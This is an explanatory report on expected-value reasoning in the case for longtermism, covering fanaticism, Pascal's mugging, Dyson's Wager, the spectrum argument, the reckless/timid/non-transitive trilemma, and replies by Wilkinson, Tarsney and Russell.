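# Expected-value fanaticism and the independence assumption in the case for prioritising long-term risks

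## The expected-value argument for putting long-term risks first

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future should weigh heavily when people decide how to do good. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a strong form of this view, in which those effects are the most important feature of anything people do today. Much of the debate concerns existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Longtermists argue that a very small cut in the probability of such a catastrophe can be worth more than a large, certain benefit to people alive now.

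The argument belongs partly to ethics and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and consists mostly of multiplication. Critics dispute the numbers, but two objections would remain even if everyone agreed on them. Some philosophers deny that a very small probability can outweigh a guaranteed good whenever the stakes are large enough. Others doubt that we can value helping people now separately from protecting the future, since wars, epidemics and political breakdown may leave a society less able to survive later dangers.

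In this report, a long-term risk is a possible existential catastrophe, which matters mainly because of the future it would remove. A nearer harm is a harm to people now or soon, such as deaths from malaria, that is not itself an existential catastrophe.

### Outcomes, prospects and expected value

An outcome is a way the world could turn out, described fully enough to settle how good it is. A donor deciding between two charities chooses between prospects rather than directly choosing an outcome. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

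These probabilities are degrees of confidence rather than frequencies, because humanity has no record of its own extinctions to count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes the probability of a catastrophe to be roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have in it on present evidence. He illustrates this with an empty cave, which is still unsafe to enter for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

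The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The online introduction *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example in which Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, compared with one for A, so a donor who maximises expected value gives to B, even knowing that it will probably save no one. The expected value stays the same if the probability falls and the number of lives rises by the same factor, so a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people is also worth 10 lives.

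Decision theorists also use expected utility, which is the same sum with each outcome's value replaced by its utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to value. A utility function could assign less utility to the second thousand lives than to the first, or have an upper limit that no number of lives can exceed. The argument in its basic form gives every life equal weight.

The argument also needs a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. This is usually the total view, on which a world is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. Two similar lives are then worth twice as much as one, regardless of when they take place or whether the people already exist. Bostrom adopts these claims as simplifying assumptions that one could relax. Greaves and MacAskill also begin from total welfare and expected value, though they later argue that their case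 still holds under several rival theories of value. The total view counts one more future person with a good life as much as one present person whom a bednet saves from malaria, so the argument can count each as "a life" and add them together.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing, and civilisation so far may be only a tiny fraction of what it could become.

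Bostrom puts a number on this. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life (a one followed by eighteen zeros), or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose someone lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth is 10⁻⁶, and so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected gain is

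10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

a hundred million, or in Bostrom's phrasing at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. He regards 10¹⁶ as the conservative figure, since it leaves out the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. With both included, his estimate is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider, if anything, too low, and their "low" estimate is 10¹⁸. They add a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ for readers who worry that the whole case depends on small chances of science-fiction futures. For this estimate, they assign no probability to space settlement or digital minds, and assume that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, a million years or 10⁴ centuries, with 10¹⁰ (ten billion) lives per century. They calculate that, on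 the restricted estimate, Bostrom's risk reduction of one millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper also reaches 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% probability that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, again at ten billion lives per century. Such a small probability is enough because an expected number is an average weighted by probability, so large possible populations can raise it much more than small ones can lower it. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the estimate, but even a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years multiplies it by a hundred.

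### One budget, two options

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sets up the choice as a philanthropist's decision about a single grant of $1 million. Option N ("near-term") spends it on public health in poor countries. Option L ("long-term") spends it on lowering existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. A simplified version of his case is enough to follow the argument. Let one budget be able to do either of two things:

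- N saves 1,000 lives for certain.
- L lowers the probability of human extinction by 10⁻⁹, one in a billion.

These numbers are illustrative and keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity survives and none if it goes extinct. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if the donor does neither.

| Option | Probability of extinction | Lives saved now | Expected total |
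|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *p* | 0 | (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁴ |
| N | *p* | 1,000 | (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁴ + 1,000 |
| L | *p* − 10⁻⁹ | 0 | (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁴ + 100,000 |

L's expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 100,000, which is 100 times N's. The starting risk *p* doesn't affect the comparison, so a donor who has no idea how likely extinction is gets the same answer.

The starting risk drops out of the calculation only because the reduction is absolute. Thorstad (2023) explains the distinction in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. An absolute reduction subtracts a fixed amount from the risk, whereas a relative reduction removes a fraction of it. If the risk starts at 10%, L lowers it to 9.9999999%. A relative reduction of one in a billion would lower the same risk by only 10⁻¹⁰ and be worth 10,000 lives, a tenth as much as L.

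Greaves and MacAskill take $4,000 as the cost of saving a life with bednets, which would give N a budget of $4 million. If we scale their other estimates to that budget and keep the assumption of 10¹⁴ future lives, a further search for large asteroids would save about one life in expectation, and strengthening healthcare systems against extinction-level pandemics would save about 800. Work on the safety of artificial superintelligence would save four million, though they say they have no hard quantitative evidence for that figure. It depends on their judgement that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and that $1 billion, well spent, would avert at least 1% of such cases. L, at 100,000 lives, is far above their asteroid and pandemic figures and well below their AI figure.

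### The argument in four premises

The comparison between N and L is an instance of a general argument:

1. The value of the long future is vast.
2. People can now shift the probability of losing that future.
3. People should rank their options by expected value, however small the probabilities.
4. Help for people now is worth only its direct benefit, because it leaves the long future unaffected.

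It follows that options like L are better than options like N, given figures anything like those in the table. Whether anyone has a duty to choose the better option is a separate question, which Greaves and MacAskill also address.

Longtermists usually present the argument a little differently. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley begin with the huge number of people who could exist, add the moral claim that consequences matter equally whenever they occur, and then ask whether anyone can predictably affect the far future. These steps roughly match premises 1 and 2. Longtermists tend to treat ranking by expected value and the independence of N from the long future as working assumptions, which readers can easily miss.

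The vastness of the future does the multiplying. With only ten more centuries to come, at ten billion lives each, the future would hold 10¹¹ lives, L would be worth 100 of them, and N would win by ten to one. The two options break even at 10¹² future lives. The theory of value matters here as much as astronomy or demography does. Someone who cares only about people already alive can still value L, since extinction would kill them too, but one billionth of roughly eight billion people is eight lives. Thorstad mentions a position of this kind, on which creating happy people has no moral importance in itself, as one that could hold out against even astronomical numbers. (He also has doubts about the size of the stakes on the total view's own terms, which are a separate matter.)

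A vast future gives people a reason to act only if some available action affects it, and most effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the washing-out hypothesis, which says that influence on the world might decay so quickly with time that near-term effects dominate the sum. They accept that this happens in some decisions but deny that it happens with extinction, because extinction is a persistent state, one that the world will stay in for an extremely long time. Humanity will almost certainly not evolve a second time, and if it survives the dangers of the near future, they expect it to last for a very long time. A donor who tips the balance between extinction and survival now therefore makes a lasting difference. Tarsney breaks the same idea into four conditions. One state must be much better than its alternative, someone must be able to raise the probability of reaching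 it, the better state must tend to last, and so must the worse one. The last condition matters because if another civilisation soon arose to replace a dead one, preventing extinction would gain only the interval between them.

A donor could agree with everything so far and still choose N. L offers a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. In the other 999,999,999 cases, the donor spends the budget and changes nothing, while 1,000 people who could have lived die. Ranking by expected value takes this into account only by multiplying the value of survival by one in a billion. If no probability is too small to count and value has no upper limit, the same reasoning applies to one chance in a trillion, or in a trillion trillion, provided that the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this thesis fanaticism, which holds that we should give up any certain good for any probability, however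 small, of some sufficiently better outcome. Longtermists acknowledge the difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill describe most of their evaluative assumptions as inessential, but say that the one about very small probabilities may be essential. Bostrom notes that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up value, and sets them aside.

The premise about N's direct benefit is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the table, N has the same *p* as doing nothing and the same 10¹⁴ lives if humanity survives. Those entries come from the causal independence assumption, not from evidence. This is the assumption that acting or failing to act on a nearer harm leaves the probability and the value of a long future unchanged. Because the stakes are so large, N's total is extremely sensitive to it. If saving 1,000 people raised or lowered the probability of extinction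 by just 10⁻¹¹, that side effect would matter as much as the 1,000 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they leave out the long-run knock-on effects of bednets. They accept that distributing bednets could, for all they have shown, be the best way to improve the far future, although they think this unlikely. Thorstad calls ignoring such effects a strong concession, since it is widely agreed that work on health and poverty contributes to economic development. In the article that contains the original calculation, Bostrom judges that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, whether good or bad, is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit.

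## What fanaticism claims

In decision theory, "fanaticism" is a claim about how a rational agent weighs small probabilities, not a description of someone's zeal.

Philosophers usually discuss fanaticism by comparing a safe bet, which is certain to bring a modest improvement, with a long shot. The long shot has a small probability of bringing something vastly better, and otherwise leaves things as they were or makes them worse.

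### The definition

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) splits fanaticism into a positive thesis about gains and a negative thesis about losses. Both theses concern any two outcomes, a better one G and a worse one B, and any probability *p* greater than zero.

- Positive fanaticism: there is some outcome A⁺ so good that a rational agent must prefer a prospect that gives A⁺ with probability *p* or more, and B otherwise, to having G for certain.
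- Negative fanaticism: there is some outcome A⁻ so bad that a rational agent must prefer having B for certain to a prospect that gives A⁻ with probability *p* or more, and G otherwise.

The positive thesis is that a slim chance of a big enough prize is worth more than a certain good, however slim the chance and however great the good. The negative thesis is that we should accept any certain loss, however heavy, to avoid any risk, however slight, of something bad enough. For example, some disaster would be terrible enough to justify letting 1,000 people die if that were the only way to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. Tarsney expects many people to find the negative thesis easier to accept, although the formal arguments apply equally to both.

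The definition specifies the probability first and the prize second, so the prize can depend on the probability. Fanatics don't have to believe that one particular prize, such as 10¹⁴ future lives, outweighs every certain good at every probability. They don't even have to choose L over N. A fanatic could decide that 10¹⁴ lives are too few to justify choosing L for its one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction, as long as she accepts that some larger prize would be enough.

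Anti-fanaticism is a stronger claim than the denial of fanaticism. The positive version is that for some G, some B and some probability *p* above zero, a rational agent must prefer G for certain to any gamble that gives an outcome, however good, with probability *p* or less and B otherwise. The negative version is that for some G, B and *p* above zero, a rational agent must prefer any gamble that gives an outcome, however bad, with probability *p* or less and G otherwise, to B for certain. One example of each kind is enough to establish anti-fanaticism, whereas fanaticism has to hold for every good and every probability.

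Both theses are about what rationality requires, so someone can reject both. They might think that rationality permits either attitude, or that it permits having no settled preference between some safe bets and long shots. Tarsney calls such views permissivism and defends one of them.

### Expected value and expected utility

Write v(G) for the value of G, and so on. The long shot has a higher expected value than G when

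*p* × v(A⁺) + (1 − *p*) × v(B) > v(G), or equivalently v(A⁺) > v(B) + (v(G) − v(B)) / *p*.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is finite for every *p* above zero, so if value has no upper limit, some outcome has a value greater than it. A higher probability reduces the value required. Maximising expected value therefore implies positive fanaticism, and the same steps with the signs reversed give negative fanaticism if value has no lower limit. If G saves 1,000 lives, B saves none and *p* is one in a billion, the prize must exceed 10¹² lives. If *p* is one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰), the prize must exceed 10¹⁰³ lives.

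On the total view, value has no upper limit, because every additional good life adds its own value however many others there are. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) finds that many rival theories also allow unlimited value, so giving up the total view wouldn't necessarily impose a limit. Even someone who cares only about average well-being can face a similar long shot, in which the prize is one enormously long, blissful life instead of an enormous number of lives.

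Expected utility theory is more flexible because it requires an agent to rank prospects by the expectation of some utility function but doesn't specify which one. The table below compares three illustrative functions for an agent who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving many more.

| Utility of saving *x* lives | Utility of the safe bet | Prize the long shot needs |
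|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1,000 | more than 10¹² lives |
| √*x* | about 31.6 | more than 10²¹ lives |
| *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000) | about 0.001 | no number is enough |

The first function is linear, so an agent who uses it maximises expected lives saved. The third is bounded. Each extra life still raises utility, but the total never reaches 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of any prize therefore has an expected utility below one billionth, while the safe bet has about a thousandth, so no prize can make the gamble better. The square root function gives each extra life less utility than the last, but total utility still grows without limit, so an agent who uses it can still be fanatical. To avoid fanaticism within expected utility theory, an agent needs an upper bound on utility for gains and a lower bound for losses, though this remedy has problems of its own.

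### Three test cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced Pascal's mugging in a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong. In this thought experiment, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaced the threat with a promise. In this dialogue, a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal, whose utility function is unbounded and who considers two happy days exactly twice as good as one. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers to return tomorrow with a magical reward if Pascal hands over his wallet now.

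In the example quoted in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger will keep his word, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair trade for the money. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he pays.

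Yudkowsky's threat is a case for negative fanaticism, and Bostrom's promise is a case for positive fanaticism. But a fanatic could refuse both muggers. Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom, observes that the mugger reveals the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. The definition of fanaticism also fixes the probability before the prize, but Pascal could insist on hearing the promise first, and trust the mugger less the more he promises. If he gives a promise of *n* happy days a probability of 1/*n*², its expected value is 1/*n* of a day, and no large promise is worth his wallet. Fanaticism is a view about how to weigh a probability once we have it, and whether a stranger's wild promise deserves a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ or something far smaller is a separate question about evidence.

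Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, doesn't involve a suspicious stranger. A donor has $2,000, which would certainly prevent one death if spent on bednets. The money could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that such computers might run forever on a finite amount of energy if the universe has the right structure. It probably doesn't, but if it does, and this particular donation makes the research succeed, the computers could support infinitely many blissful lives.

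Wilkinson supposes that the chance might be one in a googol and notes that expected value theory still favours the research, even if the bednets would save a billion people. The number of blissful lives need not be infinite. If the bednets would save one life, any finite number above a googol would give the same ranking, and Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite values. Many people will still find the conclusion absurd, but they can't attribute it to the donor's gullibility, because Wilkinson stipulates that the probability is reasonable.

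In both of those cases, the fanatic gives up something fairly small. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes a choice in which the fanatic gives up much more. One option guarantees an excellent future for all sentient life on Earth, with hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness for large populations. The other is a gamble with a one-in-a-googol chance of an even better future, and otherwise everyone dies at once. If fanaticism is true, the gamble is rationally required as long as the better future is good enough. Tarsney expects most people to prefer the guaranteed future however good the other one is.

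The definition covers this case because it puts no limit on how good G is or how bad B is. People can therefore reject fanaticism without refusing every long-shot gamble. Someone might happily risk a penny on a one-in-a-googol chance of utopia but refuse to risk utopia itself at those odds. If rationality permits that refusal however good the prize, fanaticism is false.

### Views that resemble fanaticism

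Pascal's wager holds that if believing in God has any chance of bringing an infinitely good afterlife, it has infinite expected value and beats every finite good. The same prize is enough however small the chance, whereas a fanatic who maximises expected value needs a larger finite prize each time the probability falls. Someone could dismiss infinite value as meaningless and still be a fanatic. Tarsney restricts the definition to finite outcomes because otherwise the certain good G could be eternity in heaven. Even a committed fanatic would refuse to trade that for a slim chance of something else, so she wouldn't count as a fanatic under the definition.

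Fanaticism doesn't require a taste for risk either. Risk-seeking people prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same expected value. An expected-value maximiser and an agent who uses the square-root function in the table are both fanatics, but neither is risk-seeking. The first is indifferent between the two options. The second is risk-averse, and would rather save 100 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 300. A risk-seeking person also need not be a fanatic. He might prefer an even chance of saving 150 lives to saving 100 for certain, but ignore any chance below one in a million.

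Another common complaint against longtermism is that it asks too much of people. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* distinguishes this complaint from fanaticism, since a moral theory could demand enormous sacrifices but only when the benefit is likely or certain. A rule that rich people must give away nine-tenths of their income to save lives with near certainty would be very demanding but not fanatical. The essay also argues that caring about small risks doesn't make someone a fanatic. Wearing a seatbelt on a 500-mile drive, which carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, is sensible but requires giving up almost nothing, whereas a fanatic must be willing to give up arbitrarily large goods.

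Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a problem about moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory, which most stakeholders favour, and 1% in a theory of strict duties. Under the utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, so the left is better. Under the theory of strict duties, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighting the scores by confidence gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% confidence.

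Fanaticism can also arise from moral uncertainty, where the multiplication is the same but the small number is one's confidence in a moral theory instead of the probability of an event. Someone who is certain that the total view is correct can still face Dyson's Wager. A method for stopping one moral theory from dominating the others, such as taking the median of their scores, would not help her because she has only one theory.

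### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

In the definition and the three cases, the safe bet has a single known outcome. Tarsney thinks real choices rarely look like this and compares two tables to show the difference. The columns are states, meaning ways the world might be that the agent can't control, and ε is a very small number. In the first table, the long shot has a small probability of a large prize.

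| | State 1 (probability 1 − 2ε) | State 2 (probability 2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/ε |

In the second table, the prize is quite likely whichever option the agent chooses.

| | State 1 (probability 0.5 − ε) | State 2 (probability 0.5 + ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1 + 1/ε | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/ε |

Let ε be one in a million, so the prize is worth a million. In the first table, the safe bet has an expected value of 1 and the long shot has 2. In the second, they have 500,000 and 500,001. The long shot is ahead by 1 in both tables, but the second choice contains no improbable outcomes. There, the safe bet adds 1 to the payoff whatever happens and leaves a 49.9999% chance of the prize, while the long shot raises that chance to 50.0001%. Tarsney believes that anyone who finds expected-value reasoning too fanatical in the first table will feel the same about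 the second.

Voting has the structure of the second table. A candidate already has some middling chance of winning, and one person's vote raises it slightly, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. Someone who stays at home and watches television for an hour also faces an uncertain outcome, because she doesn't know who will win, but the hour of television is a sure improvement to whichever result occurs.

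The choice between N and L is similar. If the starting risk is 10%, N saves 1,000 lives and leaves the chance of a long future at 90%, while L raises that chance to 90.0000001%. A long future is likely but not certain under either option.

People naturally describe L as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world. Tarsney suggests that they describe such choices this way because they think about the difference their choices make, when they ought to care about how well things turn out. He also notes that even the difference may be more complicated, since every choice might have a substantial chance of causing an extinction and an almost equal chance of preventing one if history is sensitive enough to tiny changes.

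The definitions given earlier don't settle the choice between N and L, because neither option guarantees a particular outcome. Tarsney calls them the narrow versions for this reason. Someone who refuses to gamble away utopia may still accept or reject L. Rejecting L on anti-fanatical grounds requires the more general thesis that some sure improvement is large enough, and some probability small enough, that a rational agent should never give up the improvement to shift that much probability from any outcome to any other, whatever the starting odds. For example, twenty more happy years for one person might always be worth at least as much as a sufficiently tiny increase in the probability of any outcome. This thesis is much stronger than narrow anti-fanaticism, and maximising a bounded utility function in its usual form satisfies only the narrow version.

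## Arguments that we must accept fanaticism

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit, but that won't persuade someone who rejects expected value theory for this reason. Wilkinson notes that even the few defenders of fanatical verdicts have mostly accepted them only because expected value theory implies them. He and others have since looked for weaker premises that lead to the same conclusion. They usually state their arguments in terms of gains.

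### The spectrum argument

Suppose that a rescuer can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise save nobody. Most people would trade the certainty for the 99% chance, and someone who wouldn't might do so if it were a chance of saving a million. The rescuer can then make another trade like it, giving up a hundredth of her remaining chance of success for a much larger number of lives. The table shows what happens if the number of lives grows tenfold with each trade.

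| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10³ |
| 1 | 99% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 98.01% | 10⁵ |
| 100 | about 36.6% | 10¹⁰³ |
| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁶² |
| 2,062 | just under one in a billion | 10²⁰⁶⁵ |

After 22,911 trades, her chance of saving anyone is below one in a googol.

This is the spectrum argument, and it has two premises. The first, which Tarsney calls Non-Timidity, is that for some fraction below 1 (0.99 in the table), a good enough improvement in the prize always makes up for multiplying its probability by that fraction. The second is transitivity, which means that if one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. So if each prospect in the chain is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

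Neither premise involves expected value, so the rescuer doesn't have to think that saving ten times as many lives is ten times as good. She can demand any prize at each step, as long as some prize would be enough. The probability can also fall by much less than 1% at each step. In Wilkinson's version, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, each step multiplies the probability by 0.999999, and it takes about 20.7 million steps to get below one in a billion.

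The obvious reply is to deny Non-Timidity, as anyone with a bounded utility function must. A rescuer who uses the bounded function introduced earlier, *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000) for *x* lives saved, accepts the first five trades, which leave her with a 95.1% chance of saving 100 million people and an expected utility of about 0.9416. The sixth trade would lower her chance to 94.1%. Because her utility can never reach 1, her expected utility after that trade would be below 0.9415 however many people it might save, so she turns it down.

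Some people will find this refusal easier to accept than fanaticism. Wilkinson concedes that the only obvious problem with denying the premise is that it clashes with intuition, and that his readers may not think this matters much. Tarsney thinks the argument mainly weakens the presumption against fanaticism. Fanaticism is very counterintuitive, but so is the rescuer's sixth decision, and we can't tell by intuition alone which is worse.

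### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, turn this clash into a trilemma. They show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory implies fanaticism about gains.
- A timid theory permits someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain in order to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
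- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. Someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops is too timid. Someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because they might win tomorrow's lottery is reckless. Most people avoid both mistakes in daily life. The trilemma arises when the prizes can grow without limit, because no transitive theory can then avoid both.

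A non-transitive rescuer could approve of every trade in the chain and still prefer the original 1,000 lives to the final gamble. But if she had to choose from the whole list at once, every option would be worse than some other option. Wilkinson adds that the most compelling arguments against transitivity assume several kinds of moral value, so they don't help someone who cares only about total well-being.

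Wilkinson argues that timidity, besides requiring an odd refusal, can make our choices depend on scale alone. Suppose that a long shot with some tiny probability of success is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however many lives it could save. It might still be better than saving some smaller number for certain. Under the function above, saving one life for certain has a utility of about 0.000001, and a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a million has an expected utility of about 0.000005, so the gamble is better. If every number of lives is multiplied by 1,000, saving 1,000 lives for certain has a utility of about 0.001, while a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a billion has an expected utility of only about 0.00001, so the certain option is better.

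Alternatively, the long shot might never be better than a certain good, even one as small as sparing one person a headache. Then, however finely we divide the range between the long shot's tiny probability and certainty, there must be two neighbouring probabilities, perhaps 30% and 30.0001%, such that no prize at the lower one is better than any good at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of improvements like the rescuer's would lead from the certain good to the long shot. An astronomical number of lives at 30% would then be no better than one spared headache at 30.0001%. Rules that ignore all probabilities below a threshold have this problem at the threshold, while a bounded utility function makes rankings depend on scale.

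Sensitivity to scale seems the easier consequence to accept. Someone can agree that the thousandth life matters as much as the first and still be more cautious when the certain good is larger. Wilkinson replies that the total view, as he understands it, only compares differences in value and provides no absolute zero or unit. A ranking that changes with scale therefore relies on facts about value that the theory doesn't recognise. He acknowledges that a version with a fixed scale would avoid this objection, though he considers it less simple and sees no independent reason to adopt it.

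### Lives that a choice cannot affect

A timid person might accept these drawbacks, but her choices may also depend on people she cannot affect. That would violate separability, the principle that parts of the world that a choice doesn't affect should not change how we rank its options.

Philosophers first raised the Egyptology objection against the view that a world is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether the child would raise the average over everyone who ever lives, so prospective parents would need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson argues that a version of this objection applies to non-fanatics.

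Suppose the rescuer applies her bounded function to the total number of good lives in all of history, rather than to the number she saves. She can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving ten million. The table shows how much expected utility each option adds.

| Other good lives in history | Added by the safe bet | Added by the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000999 | 0.000909 |
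| 100 million | 0.000000098 | 0.00000089 |

She takes the safe bet if there have been no other good lives, but the long shot if there have been 100 million, even though neither option affects those lives. This violates what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking.

She could satisfy this principle by applying her function only to the lives that her own choice saves. But she also doesn't know how well the rest of history went, and this creates a further problem. Beckstead and Thomas make an argument about a distant galaxy, which Russell (2021) sets out in a table in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. The table below is similar, with illustrative numbers. The columns are three ways the world might be, and the entries are numbers of happy lives.

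| | Probability 98% | Probability 1% | Probability 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Large project and galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project and galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The large project is obviously better than the small one, since it has a much higher chance of creating many more happy lives. By separability, it should still be better once we include a galaxy that neither project affects. It follows that a 98% chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 99% chance of 1,000. A timid person eventually has to refuse trades of this kind, so the argument gives support for Non-Timidity that does not rest only on intuition about the trade itself. If she accepts separability and transitivity, she can accept every trade in the chain.

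### The Indology objection

In the galaxy example, the number of distant lives happens to be linked to the success of the large project. Wilkinson's Indology objection uses stochastic dominance instead of such a link. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists deny that the dominating prospect is better.

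A long shot doesn't usually dominate a safe bet, since the safe bet is more likely to achieve at least a modest improvement. But the long shot can dominate once we include uncertainty about the rest of history. Saving 1,000 lives for certain makes a difference to whether total value reaches a given level only if the rest of history falls short of that level by 1,000 lives or fewer. The long shot makes a difference if it succeeds and the rest of history falls short by any amount up to the value the long shot would add.

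Suppose the long shot has a one-in-1,000 chance of paying off, and there is a 50% chance that the rest of history falls short of a given level of value by an amount the prize would cover. Suppose also that there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that it falls short by 1,000 lives or fewer. The safe bet then raises the chance of reaching that level by 0.0001, and the long shot raises it by 0.0005. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot raises the chance of reaching every level by at least as much as the safe bet does, and so dominates it. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but gives extreme values much higher probabilities. The distribution's scale would need to be about 10¹² lives for a one-in-a-billion long shot to dominate saving 1,000 lives for certain.

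Wilkinson then imagines that the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. A non-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must prefer the long shot while she is uncertain about that history. She could spend years on excavations and find out exactly how well its people lived. She knows from Background Independence that, whatever she discovers, she will then judge the long shot no better than the safe bet, yet she cannot adopt that judgement now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, although he allows that someone may know too much about ancient history to have such widely spread uncertainty.

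### Russell's reply

Russell argues that fanatics cannot consistently use either argument in its general form. He begins with separability, using three lotteries. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in every case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W dominates both. If separability is true, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

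Russell then uses an extra coin to decide how the results of X and Y line up with those of W. In the table, H and T are the results of this extra coin, and the number is the toss on which the first coin lands heads.

| | H, 1 | H, 2 | H, 3 | T, 1 | T, 2 | T, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

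X and Y together create as many lives as two copies of W in every column, and this pattern continues for ever, so two copies of W cannot be better than X and Y together. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks that only the number of happy lives matters must therefore reject separability. This includes fanatics, so they too must let distant galaxies affect some of their choices.

The Indology objection has a similar problem. It relies on Negative Reflection, Russell's name for the principle that one prospect is no better than another now if it would be no better whatever you learned in answer to some question. Russell proves that fanatics who accept stochastic dominance violate this principle themselves. If fanaticism is true, some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. If two such gambles are independent and the second has slightly better prizes, the second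 is better beforehand. But once you learn its result, whatever it is, you would rather have the first gamble, which is still unresolved. This puts the fanatic in the same position as the non-fanatic who plans to excavate the Indus Valley.

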